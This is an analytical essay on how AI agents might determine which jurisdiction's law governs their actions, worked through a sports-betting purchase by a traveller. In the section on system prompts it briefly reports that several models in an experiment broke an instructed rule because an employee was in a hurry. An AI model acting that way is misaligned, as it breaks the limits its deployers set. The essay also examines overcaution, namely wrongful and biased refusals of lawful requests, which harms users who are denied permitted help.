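Some software already represents missing answers this way. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes s(LAW), a logic programming language that can return several answers to a legal question, depending on how its ambiguities are resolved. For the exchange's home law, such a program could return "lawful if federal law displaces New York's gambling law" and "possibly unlawful if it doesn't". The conflict rule then determines how the agent acts on the two answers.

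There is also some evidence that one procedure can work with different jurisdictions' rules. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino built a layer of fixed rules around AI models that gave public-sector advice, including rules on which sources a model may rely on and when it must refer a question to a person. They scored about 12,600 responses in South Australia and Victoria, and the layer improved all four models they tested. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, moving the layer from one state to the other took only a change to a configuration file. But someone had already decided which state's rules to load, and the researchers' recommendations cover only single questions and answers, not agents.

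*Governance by Design* (2026) makes a broader version of the claim. It proposes an architecture for societies of AI agents that specifies which governance functions must exist and leaves each jurisdiction to supply their content. According to the paper, this would accommodate several countries' requirements at once. That is plausible when an agent can meet different requirements together, such as two kinds of disclosure, but it can't work when duties conflict, as they do under American sanctions and the EU's blocking statute.

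Critics can object that the procedure only moves the dispute. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen argued that a court applies foreign law because a rule of its own state refers to that law, so it is still applying "norms of its own law". *On How Kelsenian Jurisprudence and Intuitionistic Logic help to avoid Contrary-to-Duty paradoxes* (2018) builds this idea into a formal account of choice-of-law rules. If Kelsen was right, the rule a court uses to choose between legal systems always belongs to one of them. The record's rule that British law overrides Nevada law was written by the deployer and belongs to neither system, so a Nevada prosecutor can ignore it.

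A programmer's example shows where the dispute goes. In *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences*, a lender has possession of a ship as security for a loan but has filed no paperwork. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, possession is enough to protect her claim against other creditors. Under the federal Ship Mortgage Act, she had to file a statement. The program contains two familiar principles for such conflicts:

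- the more recent law prevails, which favours the state code
- the higher law prevails, which favours the federal act

The principles conflict, so the programmer has to rank them too. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, but no constitution ranks Nevada law against British law. A programmer can write a preference between them in one line of code, but would have to invent that preference.

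Dividing the work among several agents doesn't remove the problem either. One agent could find the competent court, another could find the applicable law, and a third could review the result. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that this division still relies on the agents to interpret ambiguous and interlocking rules correctly.

The objection is correct that the dispute survives, mostly in the four entries marked as policy choices, but the record is still useful. An agent told only to obey the law also has to settle these points, and it may settle them differently each time without recording its choices. With the record, a named person settles them once, before anyone is hurt, and others can see and criticise the choices.

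A deployer can also change one entry in the record at a time to see which choices affect what the agent does. Suppose the exchange has no British permission. Adding Virginia to the candidate laws makes no difference, because the agent already refuses. Taking the seller out of "whose conduct counts" removes the British obstacle, because an adult customer who bets with an unlicensed company commits no offence. To agree on what the agent should do here, people therefore need to agree on whether the seller's conduct counts, but not on whether to include Virginia.

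### Databases and system prompts

Kolt and colleagues propose combining two tools to help agents determine which jurisdiction applies. One is a set of regularly updated legal databases, one for each jurisdiction, which the agent searches while it works. The other is a set of jurisdictional rules in the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model) and in the surrounding software, which could include filters that check a proposed action against the law before the agent takes it.

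This design keeps the law separate from the model. When Nevada changes its gambling rules, someone can update the database without retraining the model. A deployer could also give a betting agent and a medical agent different prompts.

In the traveller's case, the prompt might read: "For betting, apply the law of the user's location, according to her phone, and also check the law of the seller's location." The agent would then search the British and New York databases. The British database should give a usable answer. The New York database could return the gambling statutes, the federal statute and the conflicting appeals rulings, but the prompt has no instructions for handling them.

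Kolt and colleagues leave open most of what is marked as policy in the record. The prompt can specify which place to look up in a database only if someone has chosen a connecting factor. The proposal also has no rule for when two databases give opposite answers. A prompt is a weak way to enforce a choice, since several models in the toner experiment broke a rule in their instructions because an employee was in a hurry. The filters would enforce it better than a prompt, if they run outside the model.

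They also argue that outsiders should be able to inspect the system prompts companies actually use and the decisions about which jurisdiction's law a system should follow. Disclosure would let a regulator in Britain or Nevada discover that an agent ignores local law before the agent breaks it, though it wouldn't make the deployer's choice correct.

### The legal context clause

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Natasha Blycha and colleagues, November 2026) puts the rules in a contract or company policy that software can read. The "legal interlock" checks each of the agent's acts against this document beforehand. The document's legal context clause brings in outside law by listing the jurisdictions and kinds of activity in which the agent acts and identifying the statutes, regulations and court decisions that apply to them.

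Suppose the agent is about to send customer data to a supplier. The supplier's jurisdiction, the kind of data and the kind of activity determine which provisions to check. The system retrieves each provision, normally in the version now in force. If someone has translated the provision into code, a program applies it. Otherwise, either an evaluator named in the document (which can be a person, an AI model or both) reads the text, or the question goes to the responsible person. The system logs each provision it used and the version. If a higher court overrules a decision on the list, the system records that as it would an amendment to a statute.

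This covers much more of the record than a prompt does, especially the time of the check, revision and the log. It depends on governments publishing law in a usable form, which they do unevenly. Australia's federal register has a free interface that returns legislation as it stood on a given date. Singapore's online statutes have no published interface, and the authoritative text is in the government gazette. An amendment may also appear in a register only after it has taken effect, and until then an agent could apply a repealed rule and log it as current.

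The clause can list several countries and apply provisions from each to the same act, but its description includes no rule for which country's law prevails if they conflict. A drafter could let any prohibition override any permission, as some computer access-control systems do. That is the strictest-law view, and it has the same problems of fewer permitted acts and conflicting duties. Alternatively, the interlock could escalate every conflict to the responsible person, who would then have to decide whose law to follow.

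The football contract exposes another gap. The proposal's factors for selecting provisions include the counterparty's jurisdiction, which here is New York, but not the principal's current location. A drafter could add that factor, but one who didn't think of travellers would produce an agent that checks New York law but not British law.

When two companies' agents deal with each other, the companies' contract names the system that decides questions neither agent can resolve alone. If the companies are in different countries, each may want the system run in its own country. Blycha and colleagues list the choice of location as an open question and compare it to choosing a governing law or a court. The contract can't bind people who didn't sign it, such as the Munich architects, and the proposal leaves their claims to ordinary liability law.

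The interlock must also identify who is behind the other agent. Blycha and colleagues want each country to keep a register of agents whose records anyone abroad can verify. Verifying a record is easier than getting a foreign state to accept its legal effect. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which designs an identity system for agents in China, says that such an identity wouldn't automatically be valid in the EU and that there are no mutual recognition agreements for agents yet. Blycha and colleagues are still running simulations of their architecture, so no one has yet measured how much harm it prevents.

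### Six views on one purchase

The six views mostly agree on the purchase the traveller asked for. They differ much more if the exchange gets British permission, or if she asks to use a licensed London bookmaker instead.

| View | Exchange without British permission | Exchange with British permission | Licensed London bookmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts' choice-of-law rules | No answer | No answer | No answer |
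| Every place targeted or affected | Refuse | Unsettled, because New York law also counts | Buy |
| Home law, if Nevada's rules travel with her | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Home law, if Nevada's rules stop at its border | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Strictest law | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| User's location | Refuse | Buy | Buy |
| Prediction and asking | Refuse, unless she and the deployer accept the seller's likely offence | Depends on the forecast for New York | Buy |

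The table treats the law where the user lives as the home law. If the deployer's law counted instead, a Californian deployer's agent would probably refuse the exchange, and perhaps the bookmaker too.

Because the views agree in the first column, a deployer can program that refusal without choosing among them. The same agreement could mislead a tester, because an agent that refuses the unlicensed exchange might be following British law, Nevada law or every law at once. The other two purchases would identify an agent that follows British law, but they wouldn't distinguish one that applies Nevada's rules everywhere from one that obeys every law, since both refuse all three. To tell those two apart, the tester would need a purchase that Nevada allows and one of the other places forbids.

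### Whether law has an answer before a court rules

The choice-of-law view assumes that an agent can work out the right answer as a judge would, whereas on the prediction view the agent only estimates what a judge will do. The two methods differ in practice if judges often depart from what the written law seems to require.

An experiment on choice of law suggests that they do. Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 American federal judges a case in which a passenger sued her friend, the driver, over a car crash. The crash happened in one state and both friends lived in another. The judges had to apply either Kansas law, which capped compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, or Nebraska law, under which the passenger would get the full $750,000. Some judges were told they sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place of the accident. Others were told they sat in South Dakota,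 which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived.

The judges chose the law the researchers had marked as correct only 52% of the time. Making one of the friends more sympathetic didn't explain their choices. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then gave the same case to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both chose the marked answer every time.

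If GPT-5 had predicted these judges' decisions from its own reading of the law, it would have been right about half the time. A specification therefore has to state whether the agent should interpret the law itself or predict how a court would rule, because a model can interpret the law perfectly and still predict rulings little better than chance.

The result doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. Posner and Saran point out that South Dakota's test leaves judges some discretion, and that departing from the formal rule may sometimes serve justice. The judges also had only 50 minutes, and no appeals court corrected them.

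Philosophers disagree about whether hard cases have right answers. Ronald Dworkin thought they nearly always do, while H. L. A. Hart thought that judges sometimes have to make new law. No experiment will settle that, but a deployer can more usefully measure whether lawyers agree, by asking ten of them to answer each open question in the record separately. If nine agree, the agent can treat the answer as known for most purposes, but if they split five to five, it should treat the question as open, even if Dworkin was right that a correct answer exists.

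### Whether refusing or breaking the law is the worse mistake

The strictest-law view treats a breach as much worse than a wrongful refusal. The prediction view makes the comparison explicit. Let p be the chance that an act is illegal, B the harm if the agent breaks the law, and R the harm if it refuses something lawful. Acting has an expected cost of pB and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, so the agent should refuse when

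p > R / (R + B).

An agent that refuses anything with more than a 20% chance of being illegal treats a breach as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a breach is 99 times as bad, as it might be for deleting someone's only archive, the threshold is 1%. The weight given to a breach should reflect the seriousness of the wrong and the harm to other people, not the expected fine.

There are good reasons not to set R near zero. Participants in the workshop whose proceedings Lawfare published noted that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance with the GDPR could give force to rarely enforced rules in ways legislators never intended. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that keeps to the speed limit even during a medical emergency.

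Wrongful refusals can also affect some groups more than others. The workshop participants discussed an agent that learns on its own that men commit more violent crime, and then refuses men's requests that it would grant to women. A deployer that counted only breaches would not notice this disparity.

On the other side, a breach often harms someone who had no say, such as the architects, while a refusal usually affects a user who can shop elsewhere or do the task herself. This supports a low threshold for refusing acts that affect strangers and a higher one for acts whose risks fall on the user.

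Deployers could narrow the disagreement by logging refusals as carefully as breaches and having lawyers check a sample of both. This would show how often each mistake happens and whom it affects, but it wouldn't determine B and R for a prescription of abortion pills, because Texas and New York disagree about which outcome is harmful.

### Whether location tracks the relevant fact

Geoblocking assumes that the law depends on where the user is. The car crash case is a counterexample, because the place of the accident decided which law applied in Wyoming's court but not in South Dakota's. With $500,000 at stake, a perfect record of the car's position would have been enough to settle which law applied in Wyoming but nearly useless for that purpose in South Dakota.

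Some rules an agent may meet depend on something other than the user's location, such as where a child ordinarily lives or who owns a company. But many common rules, including most American betting rules, depend on where the user is. Defenders and critics of geoblocking can both find plenty of examples, but the examples don't show how often an agent will meet each kind of rule.

Researchers could answer this without waiting for a court. They could take a few thousand tasks that people give a shopping agent, list the rules relevant to each, and record which fact each rule depends on. If location gave the right law for 98% of purchases, a deployer could reasonably use location by default and list the exceptions. The figure would probably be much lower for agents that handle employment, inheritance or company ownership.

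### Who may choose the law

Today the developer or deployer usually decides which jurisdiction's law an agent follows, because someone has to write the instructions before the agent can run. Legislatures, courts and users also have a claim to decide.

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide how far their own laws reach. Utah has done so for age checks by applying its law to anyone physically in the state, even if a VPN shows them elsewhere. But Utah can't decide how far British law reaches, so legislatures can resolve conflicts between countries only by agreement. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts that such agreements will be patchy. It argues that a country with a strong rule of law should refuse to trace an agent's owner for a country without one unless the owner gets equivalent legal protection. If governments follow this advice, agents may be able to deal freely only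 within groups of countries that trust each other's courts.

Courts can also decide with authority, but usually after the harm has happened and for one dispute at a time. Users know what they want and where they live. They can reasonably make a limit stricter, as the traveller does if she says that "legal" covers the seller's conduct. They have a much weaker claim to loosen a limit that protects someone else.

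The argument against leaving the choice to developers is that the choice involves more than technical judgment. The workshop participants asked whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and how it should resolve trade-offs between consumers and companies. A human lawyer who answers badly affects a few clients, while a developer's answer could apply to millions of purchases, including purchases from people who never accepted the developer's terms.

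A court or legislature could clarify part of this by deciding whether following a published specification counts as reasonable care. If it does, deployers will have a strong reason to publish their choices, and regulators will have something concrete to approve or reject. If a deployer is equally liable whichever law its agent followed, it will probably choose whatever suits the regulators it fears most and keep that choice private.
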